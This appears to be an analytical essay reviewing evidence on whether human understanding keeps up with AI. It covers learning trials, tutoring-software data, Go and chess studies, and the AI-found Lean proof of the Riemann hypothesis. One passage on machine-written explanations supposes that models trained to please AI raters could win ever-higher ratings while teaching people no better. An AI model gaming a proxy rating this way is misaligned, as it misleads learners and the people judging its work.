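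The AI in this model is also quite different from an explanation tool. General knowledge makes effort more rewarding, so a tutor that teaches people how diseases work should encourage them to learn, whereas a program that names the right treatment discourages them. The same chatbot can do either, depending largely on what people ask it for.

### Objections to the collapse model

Nobody has measured the elasticity the result depends on. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, raise this as one of five objections. They expect the elasticity to vary widely, because licensing, liability and reputation give doctors and engineers reasons to keep up their skills even when a machine answers well. An elasticity above 4 would be high. At 4, people would cut their effort by about a third if its reward fell by 10 percent. Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring how effort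 responds to the accuracy of AI, which would be useful, but the threshold of 4 applies to how effort responds to rewards.

They also object that AI already adds to general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures. The extension with machine-made knowledge addresses part of this objection, but it holds the amount of such knowledge fixed while the accuracy of advice rises. In practice, the same advances in AI are likely to increase both. If AI's contribution grew fast enough, general knowledge could increase even as people made less effort.

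They also object that the model's two kinds of knowledge are fixed, so it cannot represent new skills that come from working with AI. They point out that people have feared mental decline since Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory, and that earlier alarms mostly proved wrong. Finally, they argue that a cap on accuracy would be hard to enforce, because no company wants to sell a worse product than its competitors. The historical argument is the weakest of these because, as Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge, writing and printing stored and spread the results of reasoning, while AI can do the reasoning itself.

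Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticizes the model for treating everyone in a generation as identical and for having no overlap between generations. These assumptions matter because a few committed people can preserve much of a community's knowledge. In the example above, a tenth of the original effort was enough to maintain 40 percent of the general knowledge. If one person in ten kept learning out of curiosity, whatever the reward, and everyone else stopped, the community's knowledge would not collapse. Older experts who enjoy teaching would have a similar effect.

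The most direct evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study in which the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. Programmers stopped sharing some of their reasoning there. But they may have moved it to private chats, and the drop does not show that they understood less.

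### Models that allow both gains and losses

Gao (2025), in *Artificial or Human Intelligence?*, considers what is worth learning when AI can already solve many problems. Suppose AI attempts the easiest three-quarters of all problems and gets 90 percent of them right. A student who learns to solve those same problems raises the share solved correctly by only 7.5 percentage points, because the student's knowledge matters only when the AI makes a mistake. Learning the next tenth, which AI cannot solve, adds 10 points, but the student has to learn the first three-quarters beforehand.

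In Gao's model, students therefore either stop well short of what AI can do or go beyond it. As AI improves, fewer find it worthwhile to go beyond it, so even students who use AI wisely and never confuse its work with their own have less reason to learn. This effect can reverse if AI also reduces the effort of learning, especially for advanced material, but the more capable AI is, the more it has to reduce that effort. Testing students without AI also helps when they overestimate its accuracy.

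*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) models two mental abilities, reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge, and allows AI to help one while harming the other. Reasoning helps people acquire knowledge, which in turn helps them reason. Without AI, the two abilities settle at about 88 and 105 points, respectively, on an IQ-like scale.

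In one set of calculations by Jolakoski and colleagues, AI weakens people's reasoning directly but also helps them turn reasoning into knowledge. Both effects are expressed as fractions of the corresponding human coefficients. This table gives the results when the harmful effect is 0.5.

| Helpful effect | Change in reasoning | Change in knowledge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −5.8 | −4.1 | Decline |
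| 0.70 | −2.1 | +3.4 | Mixed |
| 1.20 | +2.3 | +12.2 | Augmentation |

Knowledge rises when the helpful effect is larger than the harmful one. Reasoning rises only when the helpful effect is more than about 1.9 times as large as the harmful one, because reasoning has to recover through the extra knowledge. A more capable AI makes the gains or losses larger but does not change these thresholds.

The decline can also start gradually and then become abrupt. This happens if AI sufficiently weakens the link from reasoning to knowledge. Both then fall gradually as AI improves, until they no longer have a stable level to settle at. As people approached that point, they would recover more and more slowly from small setbacks.

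These results are not a forecast, because Jolakoski and colleagues chose the human coefficients to match an illustrative pattern of aging and varied the AI effects over a range without fitting them to data. Different coefficients would change the figure of 1.9. In the model, the same technology can lead to either decline or augmentation, depending on how people use it.

### Trials in which AI help lowered later scores

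The best-known trial, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, involved nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. It covered about fifty classrooms in grades 9 to 11, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions on topics that made up about 15 percent of the semester's curriculum. One group practiced with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. A third used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

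| Group | Practice problems, compared with textbook group | Exam without AI, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Gao's account of the trial suggests that GPT Base did harm because students copied its answers, right or wrong, and learned little from them. The AI got about half of the problems wrong. Its errors lowered students' practice scores, even when the errors were simple arithmetic mistakes that students should have caught, but had no effect on their exam scores.

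GPT Tutor avoided the harm, but its results in the practice sessions are misleading. The researchers had given it the correct solutions, which GPT Base did not have. More importantly, students using GPT Tutor did more than twice as well in practice but no better on the exam, so the trial provides no evidence that the safer tool sped up learning.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a loss of the same size among professionals. They asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library and randomly assigned some to use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those with AI did not finish the task significantly faster and scored 17 percent lower on a later test without it. The difference in scores was 0.74 standard deviations, which would put the average AI user below about three-quarters of the other group.

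How the developers used AI seemed to matter. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin later studied recordings of the developers' screens. Developers who stayed engaged with the material kept most of the learning, while those who handed the work over to AI lost it. But the developers chose how to use the tool, so those who stayed engaged may have been more motivated or capable to begin with.

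The same overview describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. The overview also describes Fan and colleagues' study of 117 people, in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what the writers learned. In at least one other trial, however, access to an assistant raised unaided scores.

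*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. This is weaker evidence, since people who were worse at the puzzles may have been more likely to ask for help.

AI can also encourage people to cover more material less thoroughly. Gao describes an experiment by Lehmann and colleagues in which students took a programming course with or without a chatbot. Those with the chatbot covered more topics but understood each one less well. When they could copy and paste its answers, they made 42 percent of their requests for a solution before attempting the problem. Students with the chatbot were also more likely to overestimate their own ability, which makes it hard for learners to notice that they understand less.

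The losses in these trials are small compared with the pace of AI. If a score 17 percent lower meant that people learned 17 percent more slowly, the tool multiplier would be 0.83. With φ = 0 and AI doubling every six months, the slower learning would eventually add less than two months to the comprehension lag. The lag would grow much more if the losses built up, for example if students who copied answers in algebra could not follow calculus and gave up. Four class sessions are too few to show whether that happens.

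## Evidence from studies of learning

Whether small gains and losses build up depends on two exponents. The feedback exponent φ measures whether people learn faster the more they know, and the tool exponent θ measures whether learning keeps speeding up as AI improves. Nobody has estimated either exponent for AI explanation tools. But educational software has recorded millions of practice attempts, which bear on φ, and board games bear on θ because professional players have studied with superhuman programs for years.

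### Learning rates in educational software

*An Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate* (Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students. The 27 datasets covered mathematics, science, language and computer science from elementary school to college. For each step, the students' software had recorded which skill it required and whether the student got it right on the first try.

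They measured progress in log odds. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A student who is right half the time has odds of 1 and log odds of 0. At 80 percent, the odds are 4 and the log odds are 1.39. The log-odds scale allows for improvement getting harder near the top. A gain of 0.1 in log odds takes a student from 50 percent to 52.5 percent, but from 90 percent only to 90.9 percent.

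Students differed much more in where they started than in how fast they improved. At the start of practice, students at the 25th percentile got about 55 percent of answers right, and those at the 75th got about 75 percent. Students typically improved by about 0.1 log odds per attempt. Koedinger told The Hechinger Report that students start and end in different places, "but they're making progress at the same rates." *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical student needed about 7 attempts at a skill to reach 80 percent. Students with high starting knowledge needed about 4 attempts and those with low starting knowledge about 13, while fast learners needed about 7 and slow learners about 8.

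This looks like evidence that φ is close to 0, because students who knew more did not improve noticeably faster. In *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024) found the same pattern in a larger sample of 821,890 attempts by more than 15,000 students on six geometry topics. On the topic where learning rates varied least, students at the 75th percentile learned about 4 percent faster than those at the 25th, and on the topic where rates varied most, about 30 percent faster. The data came from MATHia, a tutoring program made by all three researchers' employer. They acknowledge that the statistical model estimated some quantities poorly and needs more testing.

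Those studies compare students within one skill, whereas φ mostly describes whether knowing one thing helps with learning another. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (2025) comes closer to that question, using more than 612,000 student interactions with an online chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students differed greatly in what they knew at the start, but their learning rate hardly depended on their preparation in mathematics, even on topics that relied heavily on it.

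### What the learning rate leaves out

In *Critique of Paper*, Skycak makes two objections to the 2023 study. One is that learning rates were not very similar, because students at the 75th percentile learned twice as fast per attempt as those at the 25th. This is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' figures. The typical rate was 0.09 log odds per attempt and the typical gap between those students was 0.018, so the faster students learned only about 20 percent faster.

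His other, stronger objection is that the software starts measuring only after students have read or heard an explanation. Suppose student A gets 75 percent right after the explanation and reaches 80 percent in three or four questions, while student B starts at 55 percent and takes 13 questions to reach 80 percent. Student A gains 0.29 in log odds, or 0.08 per question. Student B gains 1.19, or 0.09 per question. By this measure, student B learns slightly faster despite needing almost four times as many questions.

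Koedinger and colleagues attribute A's head start to earlier knowledge. Skycak, who has taught accelerated mathematics classes, attributes much of it to a talent for generalizing. One seventh-grader he mentored prepared for an advanced calculus exam with about 400 practice problems and got the top score of 5. Students in his class did about 4,000 problems and averaged 3.6. One gifted student's results are weak evidence about anyone else. In the learning equation, talent belongs in r, not φ.

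But the objection applies to knowledge as well as talent. If people who know more also learn more from an explanation, the benefit will appear in their higher starting point and not in their learning rate. This is a serious limitation for studying explanation tools, since the explanation usually comes before the first practice question.

The estimated learning rates also depend on how much practice the analysis includes. Some students attempt a skill a few times and others hundreds of times. In one dataset, 16 percent of the practice sequences contain 80 percent of the attempts. Lee and colleagues obtained 26 of the 27 datasets and, in the 20 where it was feasible, repeated the analysis with only the first ten attempts at each skill. The spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118 percent, while the spread in starting knowledge barely changed.

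One likely reason is that people usually improve quickly at first and slowly later, so a straight line fitted to five attempts is steeper than one fitted to 300. Another is that many tutoring programs move students on once they have mastered a skill, which leaves fast learners with short records. Lee and colleagues consider it an open question whether students differ greatly in how fast they learn, and point out that some students could both start ahead and learn faster, with the two advantages compounding.

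The choice of scale matters even more for φ. Suppose every student gains 0.1 log odds per attempt. If log odds are the measure of understanding, everyone gains the same number of points, so φ is 0. If odds are the measure, each attempt raises a student's score by about 10.5 percent from any starting level. This is exponential growth, so φ is 1. The same data therefore fit both extreme cases in the earlier equations. Researchers would need a scale that also suits AI reasoning before they could tell which value of φ matters for the comprehension gap.

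### Starting knowledge and learning gains

Many psychologists have held that knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge. *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021) combined 493 studies with about 126,000 participants to see how well starting knowledge predicts learning. The result depends on how learning is defined.

| Outcome | Average correlation with starting knowledge |
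|---|---|
| Final score | 0.53 |
| Points gained | −0.26 |
| Points gained as a share of the points available | −0.06 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that starting knowledge predicted the outcome perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it did not help predict the outcome. The last value in the table is indistinguishable from 0.

Final scores are easy to predict because they include what people already knew. Suppose five students start with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points and each gains 20. Their starting scores predict their final scores perfectly, even though they all learned the same amount. Simonsmeier and colleagues say that many researchers, themselves included, had mistaken such stable differences between people for evidence that knowledge speeds up learning.

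Points gained have a different problem. A student who starts with 90 points out of 100 can gain at most 10. Researchers often correct for this with the normalized gain:

normalized gain = (final score − starting score) / (maximum score − starting score)

On a 100-point test, someone who goes from 0 to 50 and someone who goes from 80 to 90 both have a normalized gain of one half. If φ were 0 and learning slowed near a ceiling, as in the earlier equation with Hmax, everyone would have the same normalized gain. The average correlation of about zero fits that equation well. But the ceiling here is the top test score, which need not be the limit of what people can understand.

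Lucky guesses can also hide a positive φ. A student who guesses well on the first test will appear to know more than they do and then to gain less than they did. With a correlation of 0.53 between starting and final scores, students with higher starting scores would gain more points on average only if final scores were nearly twice as spread out as starting scores, which happens in few courses.

Results also vary widely around the averages. Simonsmeier and colleagues estimate that a new study could find a correlation between prior knowledge and normalized gains anywhere from −0.69 to 0.62. Knowledge lets people group new information into larger chunks, which makes it easier to remember. It can also hinder learning, as when children who are fluent with whole numbers expect fractions to behave the same way.

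When the teaching included written instruction, the correlation between prior knowledge and normalized gains was 0.22, so people who knew more tended to learn more. Without written instruction it was −0.19, though this could be due to chance. AI explanations are mostly text, so the positive correlation for written instruction is the best evidence in the meta-analysis that φ is above 0 for explanation tools.

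Correlations cannot show whether knowledge causes faster learning. The meta-analysis includes nine randomized experiments in which researchers first taught some people relevant material. Those people scored higher at the end, but none of the experiments measured how much people improved, so the higher scores could reflect only the head start from the initial teaching.

Zachary Buchin and Neil Mulligan designed a more direct test, which Hendrick describes in *The Learning Dispatch*. Participants spent three days studying three topics in one field, such as sensation and perception, and then studied a new topic in the same field. According to *The prior knowledge paradox*, they learned it no better than topics from an unfamiliar field, although it felt easier. Witherby and Carpenter, however, found a "rich-get-richer" effect in which people who knew more about a subject learned more new facts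 about it. The Learning Scientists' *Prior Knowledge and Retrieval Practice* (2022) compares their work with an earlier experiment by Buchin and Mulligan.

Three days of psychology is a weak test of φ, because topics in perception do not depend on each other the way calculus depends on algebra. Studies of ordinary classes also cannot show how much harder calculus would be for someone who hadn't passed algebra, because nearly everyone in a calculus class has. These studies probably underestimate φ for subjects like mathematics, where much of the benefit of knowledge is being able to follow the next subject at all.

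### What Go players learned from AI

A trial of a single AI tutor can estimate the tool multiplier k, but not θ, which describes how k changes as AI improves. In a 2025 trial by Gregory Kestin and colleagues, Harvard physics students learned about twice as much from an AI tutor as in an active-learning class, and in less time. The trial covered two lessons. If a tool doubled learning in every subject and φ were 0, it would eventually shorten the comprehension lag by one AI doubling time, which is three to six months at the rates used earlier.

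The board game Go provides a longer record. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs followed by 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo, a superhuman program from 2019, to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. If KataGo's best move gave a 55 percent chance of winning and the player's move gave 52 percent, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

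The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also departed earlier in the game from known sequences of moves. Before superhuman AI, the first new move in a game scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterward, the gap was less than 0.1 points. New moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6.

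Memorizing the programs' favorite moves doesn't explain all of this improvement. About 60 percent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 almost every game has reached a sequence nobody has played before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's line. They had apparently learned something they could apply to new positions, which is part of what understanding means here. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier Go study, found that seeing the AI's reasoning process seemed to improve human decisions.

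It is harder to say whether human play jumped once or kept improving as the programs did. The yearly estimates trend upward after 2016, so the gain did not all come at once. But players may have needed several years to learn from the first superhuman programs, and their play would then have kept improving even if they learned nothing more from later ones. The study's main statistical comparison treats all the years after superhuman AI arrived as one period, so it cannot separate the two explanations, and the data end only five years after Lee's defeat.

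The score is also a poor measure of whether people keep pace with AI. It has the same ceiling problem as exam-style benchmarks, and it compares every move with the choices of a single program. Professionals could play increasingly like KataGo while newer programs moved further ahead of them. Estimating θ would require a measure of how much the programs improved over the same years.

Professional Go play stayed flat for the 66 years before AlphaGo, which is evidence about φ. Professionals had a growing library of games and commentary to study. If knowledge strongly accelerated learning, their play should have improved faster and faster. However, the analysis controlled for the identity of each player, so it may have missed improvement from new generations starting out stronger than their predecessors.

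### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players studied whatever the programs happened to show them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead tried to extract knowledge that people lacked from a program and teach it to them. They searched the neural network of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, for patterns of internal activity that corresponded to particular plans. They kept only the patterns that another AI system could learn from examples and that contained information missing from human games.

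In one position, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke an enemy pawn into attacking it, and then retreats. This detour, which seems to waste a move, weakens the defenses around the enemy king by drawing the pawn forward. A later queen sacrifice works only because of that weakness. The grandmaster who saw this position moved the bishop straight to the square where AlphaZero's ends up, but called the provocation "clever" after seeing AlphaZero's calculations.

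Four grandmasters took part, all of them among the strongest players in the world. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and then tried new ones based on the same concepts. The reported percentages work out to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
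| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points, but the smallest gain was a single puzzle. The study had no comparison group, so the gains may have come from easier later puzzles or from practice alone. The scoring may also have been too strict, because a puzzle counted as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters often mentioned that move in their comments and then played something else.

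The experiment suggests that people can follow at least some superhuman knowledge. Experts picked up some of AlphaZero's ideas from a few examples, even though its calculations were lists of moves with no explanation in words. But Schut and colleagues had discarded concepts that another AI system couldn't learn, so the results do not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable. The study also used only one program, so it does not show whether a stronger one would have taught the grandmasters more.

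### Explanations written by machines

Most people who use AI to understand something read an explanation in words. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such explanations could teach people active learning, the strategy of choosing the most informative test. Participants had to find a fault in an electrical circuit. If any one of eight components could be faulty, a test that splits them four and four always eliminates half, whereas a test that splits them one and seven usually eliminates only one. Halving the remaining components each time finds the fault in three tests.

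One program worked out the strategy from examples, and several large language models turned it into explanations. AI judges rated these explanations higher than both those from a single model and templates researchers had written for earlier experiments. Human experts then made the final selection, partly because some highly rated explanations contained serious errors.

Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 only practiced, 62 practiced and read the AI explanations, and 42 practiced and read short explanations by an expert. All then chose tests for circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The AI explanations gave no significant advantage on any of the three tasks.

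The expert's explanations gave no overall advantage either. But among the 56 people who did well on their first attempt, those who read the expert's explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those who only practiced. The AI explanations didn't help even people who did well at first. Ai and colleagues suggest that the AI explanations were too long for the task, while the expert kept to the main rule. This comparison is exploratory and the groups were small, but it fits the finding that people who know more tend to gain more from written instruction.

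DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote these explanations, date from early 2025. Today's models are far more capable, so the experiment is weak evidence about what AI can teach now. The failure of the AI judges is more worrying for θ, because if companies train models to write explanations that other models rate highly, the ratings could rise with every new model while people learn no faster.

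An explanation's accuracy is a more objective target than ratings, but improving it does not always help. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. Each line contained either a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among random peaks and valleys. A colored overlay, called a heatmap, highlighted the part of the line the AI had supposedly used. Some participants saw the highlighting in exactly the right place, while others saw highlighting that the researchers had shifted. Everyone had 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 test rounds without it.

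| Overlap between the heatmap and the true feature | Average accuracy in the test | People who could name the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Raising the overlap from 55 to 70 percent did not meaningfully change accuracy, while going from 70 to 85 percent raised it by about 8 points. Going from 85 to 100 percent added about 7 more, but this gain may have been due to chance. Even with perfect heatmaps, many people did no better than guessing. People's ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so learners with a flawed explanation had little chance of noticing that they had misunderstood.

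If written explanations work in a similar way, better AI will raise k for a while by making fewer mistakes, but accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent. Once accuracy reaches that limit, θ can stay above 0 only if explanations improve in other ways, such as clearer wording, examples better suited to the learner, or new concepts. The result may not carry over, however, because a heatmap is much simpler than a good written explanation and the typical participant finished the whole study in about 12 minutes.

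### How large the exponents could be

A φ of 1 looks unlikely on ordinary test scales, because people who know twice as much do not usually gain twice as many points. A small positive φ seems plausible for subjects that people learn by reading, but no study has estimated φ. If φ were 0.2, people would keep pace with AI only if θ were at least 0.8. Each tenfold improvement in AI reasoning would then have to make explanation tools about six times as effective. The experiments on machine-written explanations do not suggest an effect that large, but they were not designed to detect one.

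Most studies are too short to measure φ more precisely. In the earlier example of a tenfold tool, after three months people with the tool would understand 22 percent more than people without it if φ were 0, 23 percent more if φ were 0.5, and 25 percent more if φ were 1. Ordinary differences between classes could easily hide a gap of three percentage points. The studies in the meta-analysis by Simonsmeier and colleagues ran for longer, with a median of 360 days between tests, but the literature search took place in 2018, before today's AI tutors existed.

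θ should be easier to detect because AI improves so quickly. If AI reasoning doubles every six months, a θ of 0.3 would make explanation tools about 50 percent more effective in a year. An experiment would have to compare tools built on older and newer models, which none of these experiments did. Ai and colleagues used models from one period, Schut and colleagues used one chess program, and Baer and colleagues simulated the AI. Professional Go players did study with a succession of improving programs, but nobody randomly assigned some of them to keep using the old ones.

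## Evidence from mathematics and software in 2026

Most trials of learning use material that some teacher already understands. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that nobody understood, and mathematicians then tried to understand them, usually with help from the same kinds of AI. This is closer than any classroom trial to the situation the equations describe, though nobody designed it as an experiment and much of it happened within a few weeks.

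### Tao's pipeline

In a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Terence Tao described a five-stage pipeline for turning a proof into shared understanding: generation, verification, exposition, acceptance and canonical form (Tao 2026, *Mathematics in the Age of AI*). He begins with the simple goal of solving as many open problems as possible. That goal rewards wrong proofs as well as right ones, so someone has to verify them. A verified proof can still be unreadable, so someone has to explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to accept the result by digesting it and using it in their own work. Finally, the result has to reach a canonical form, the version that textbooks contain and students learn.

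AI has sped up generation and verification the most. Tao calls its record on exposition "decidedly mixed". The grammar and formatting are nearly perfect, but AI-written proofs often cover trivial steps at length, treat the new ideas too briefly and fail to relate the result to earlier work. He expects this to improve. He also thinks a proof can be too polished, because readers can tell where the difficulty is from a human author's apologies, changes of notation and unusually careful lemmas. As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

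The First Proof project has tested exposition more systematically. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but never posted online, and experts graded four AI systems' solutions for correctness and clarity. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution needed minor revisions at most. The systems used models that were public in late May, so today's models would probably do better. The test shows that AI can write an acceptable paper about a research problem, but it didn't measure what readers learned.

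Tao expects the last two stages, acceptance and canonical form, to stay slow. Acceptance depends on the judgment of volunteer editors and referees, so authors cannot speed it up by themselves. Canonical form takes even longer, because mathematicians have to find the natural generality of a result, replace the first proof with the right one, connect the result to neighboring ones, and agree on all of this.

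Suppose the five stages can handle 100, 50, 30, 10 and 5 results a month. If AI makes the first three ten times faster, they can handle 1,000, 500 and 300, but still only five results a month will reach the textbooks. The rest will pile up before the slow stages. Tao calls this proof indigestion, and notes that journals had trouble finding referees even before modern AI.

He gives no figures for how long the last stages take, and part of his argument seems too pessimistic. Finding the right proof is partly a search, and an AI system could try a hundred definitions to see which one gives the simplest theory. Agreement is harder to speed up, but people might agree more quickly if they could see the consequences of each choice worked out in full.

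### What a Lean check covers

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step (Taylor 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). New proofs can build on Mathlib, Lean's library of checked mathematics.

The biggest test of Lean so far began on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is about the zeta function,

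ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum is finite when s is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to nearly all complex numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from zeros at the negative even numbers, ζ(s) equals zero only when the real part of s is ½. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) tells general readers that this means the prime numbers never stray too far from their expected distribution.

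Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. He released it only as Lean code, and within a day people who knew Lean well had established that it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two programs confirmed that the code proved exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

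All of this can be done without following the argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they had full confidence in the proof and looked forward to work explaining its new ideas.

### How the Riemann proof became shorter

*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of a written version as about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had put it at more than 250,000 pages but, Landymore reports, later said that this was a joke. The Lean code was no easier to read. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that it had about 175,000 files, only one of which contained any comments.

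Volunteers began by removing code that the final theorem didn't use. One project found that this could shorten the proof by only about 8 percent, and its trimmed version never compiled. In the Lean community's repository, volunteers removed about a fifth. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a complete rewrite in two editions. The readable edition has a clearer structure and a guide for readers, while the compact edition is meant to use as little code as possible.

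The table combines Jay's figures for the compact edition with Dehaye's dated counts for the others (*News from the front lines of AI disruption*, 2026).

| Date | Version | Lines, including comments and blank lines | Lines of code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 20 | Original | 17,507,967 | |
| November 25 | Readable edition | 477,927 | About 300,000 |
| November 25 | Compact edition | About 113,000 | About 76,000 |
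| November 26 | Original after community trimming | 13,737,791 | |
| November 27 | Readable edition | 480,238 | |

Many published comparisons mix the two kinds of count. Jay's reduction of more than 99.5 percent compares only the code in the compact edition with every line of the original. Dehaye's statement that the readable edition is 29 times shorter is consistent with a comparison to the trimmed version, not the original. When every line of each version is counted, the readable edition is about 37 times shorter than the original and the compact edition about 155 times shorter.

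Progress then slowed. By the morning of November 27, contributors had merged more than 2,000 further changes into the readable edition, but it had grown slightly longer. The number of definitions and lemmas that the final theorem depends on had fallen by only 1.5 percent. Dehaye, a mathematician who used to work on the zeta function, thinks the effort is stuck and needs a new idea. That may be right, but two days of little change are weak evidence of a lasting limit.

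### How much of it people understand

Some of the proof is already clear to experts. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into 14 components and describes the overall argument in three steps:

1. A long argument from number theory gives an upper bound on certain weighted sums over prime numbers.
2. If the zeta function had a zero with a real part greater than ½, those sums would eventually break the bound. No such zero exists.
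3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each zero on one side of the line with a zero on the other. No zero can lie on the left either, so all of them lie on the line.

The last two steps use well-understood methods. Naskręcki's project also used Lean to check that the hypothesis follows if the bound holds. Almost all the difficulty is in the first step, which uses chains of about √x linked constructions called theta lifts, where x is the size of the numbers involved.

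Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, began publishing a guide the day after the announcement. He describes the guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), as a working draft written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The first version had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. A reader who mastered all 265 pages would know how the proof fits together but would still have to take its hardest part on trust.

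*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists what else people had produced by November 30. Rubinstein had added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had used Claude to draft a 73-page account that marks the steps taken on trust. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) has an interactive introduction for readers without a mathematical background, written by Claude Fable 5.2, with sliders for trying different values of s. Most of it explains the hypothesis, which is much easier to understand than the proof.

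McBurnett describes the original proof as code that no human has read through. Alpöge acknowledged that he had released it before mastering much of the mathematics around it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, experts couldn't make sense of the outline in his announcement, and one said that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. A few days after the release, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and one of Lean's best-known advocates, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

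The proof is hard to understand partly because of its breadth. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years.

People have already built on the result. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates points out, and those theorems now hold without that assumption. The company Axiom has also extended the method to whole families of number systems, though its result still depends on three published theorems. But there is little sign yet that people can explain or adapt the argument without the AI.

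### A shorter proof and a better-understood one

A shorter text does not necessarily help readers understand more. For example, Anthropic's edition meant for people has about four times as much code as its compact one. Lean also has commands that search for a proof automatically. Replacing fifty explicit steps with one such command shortens the file, but a reader learns less from it about why the claim holds.

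At ten seconds a line, reading the original would take about 24 years of full-time work, the readable edition about 33 weeks and the compact edition about 8 weeks. These are low estimates, because few people could understand an unfamiliar line of Lean in ten seconds. Still, the rewrite made the code short enough for a small team to divide up and read.

The rewrite cut the code's length 37-fold in five days, but the number of people who could explain the main inequality hardly changed. The rewrite therefore shouldn't be treated as a 37-fold gain in understanding. In the earlier equations, a gain of that size would remove 31 months of comprehension lag if AI doubled every six months.

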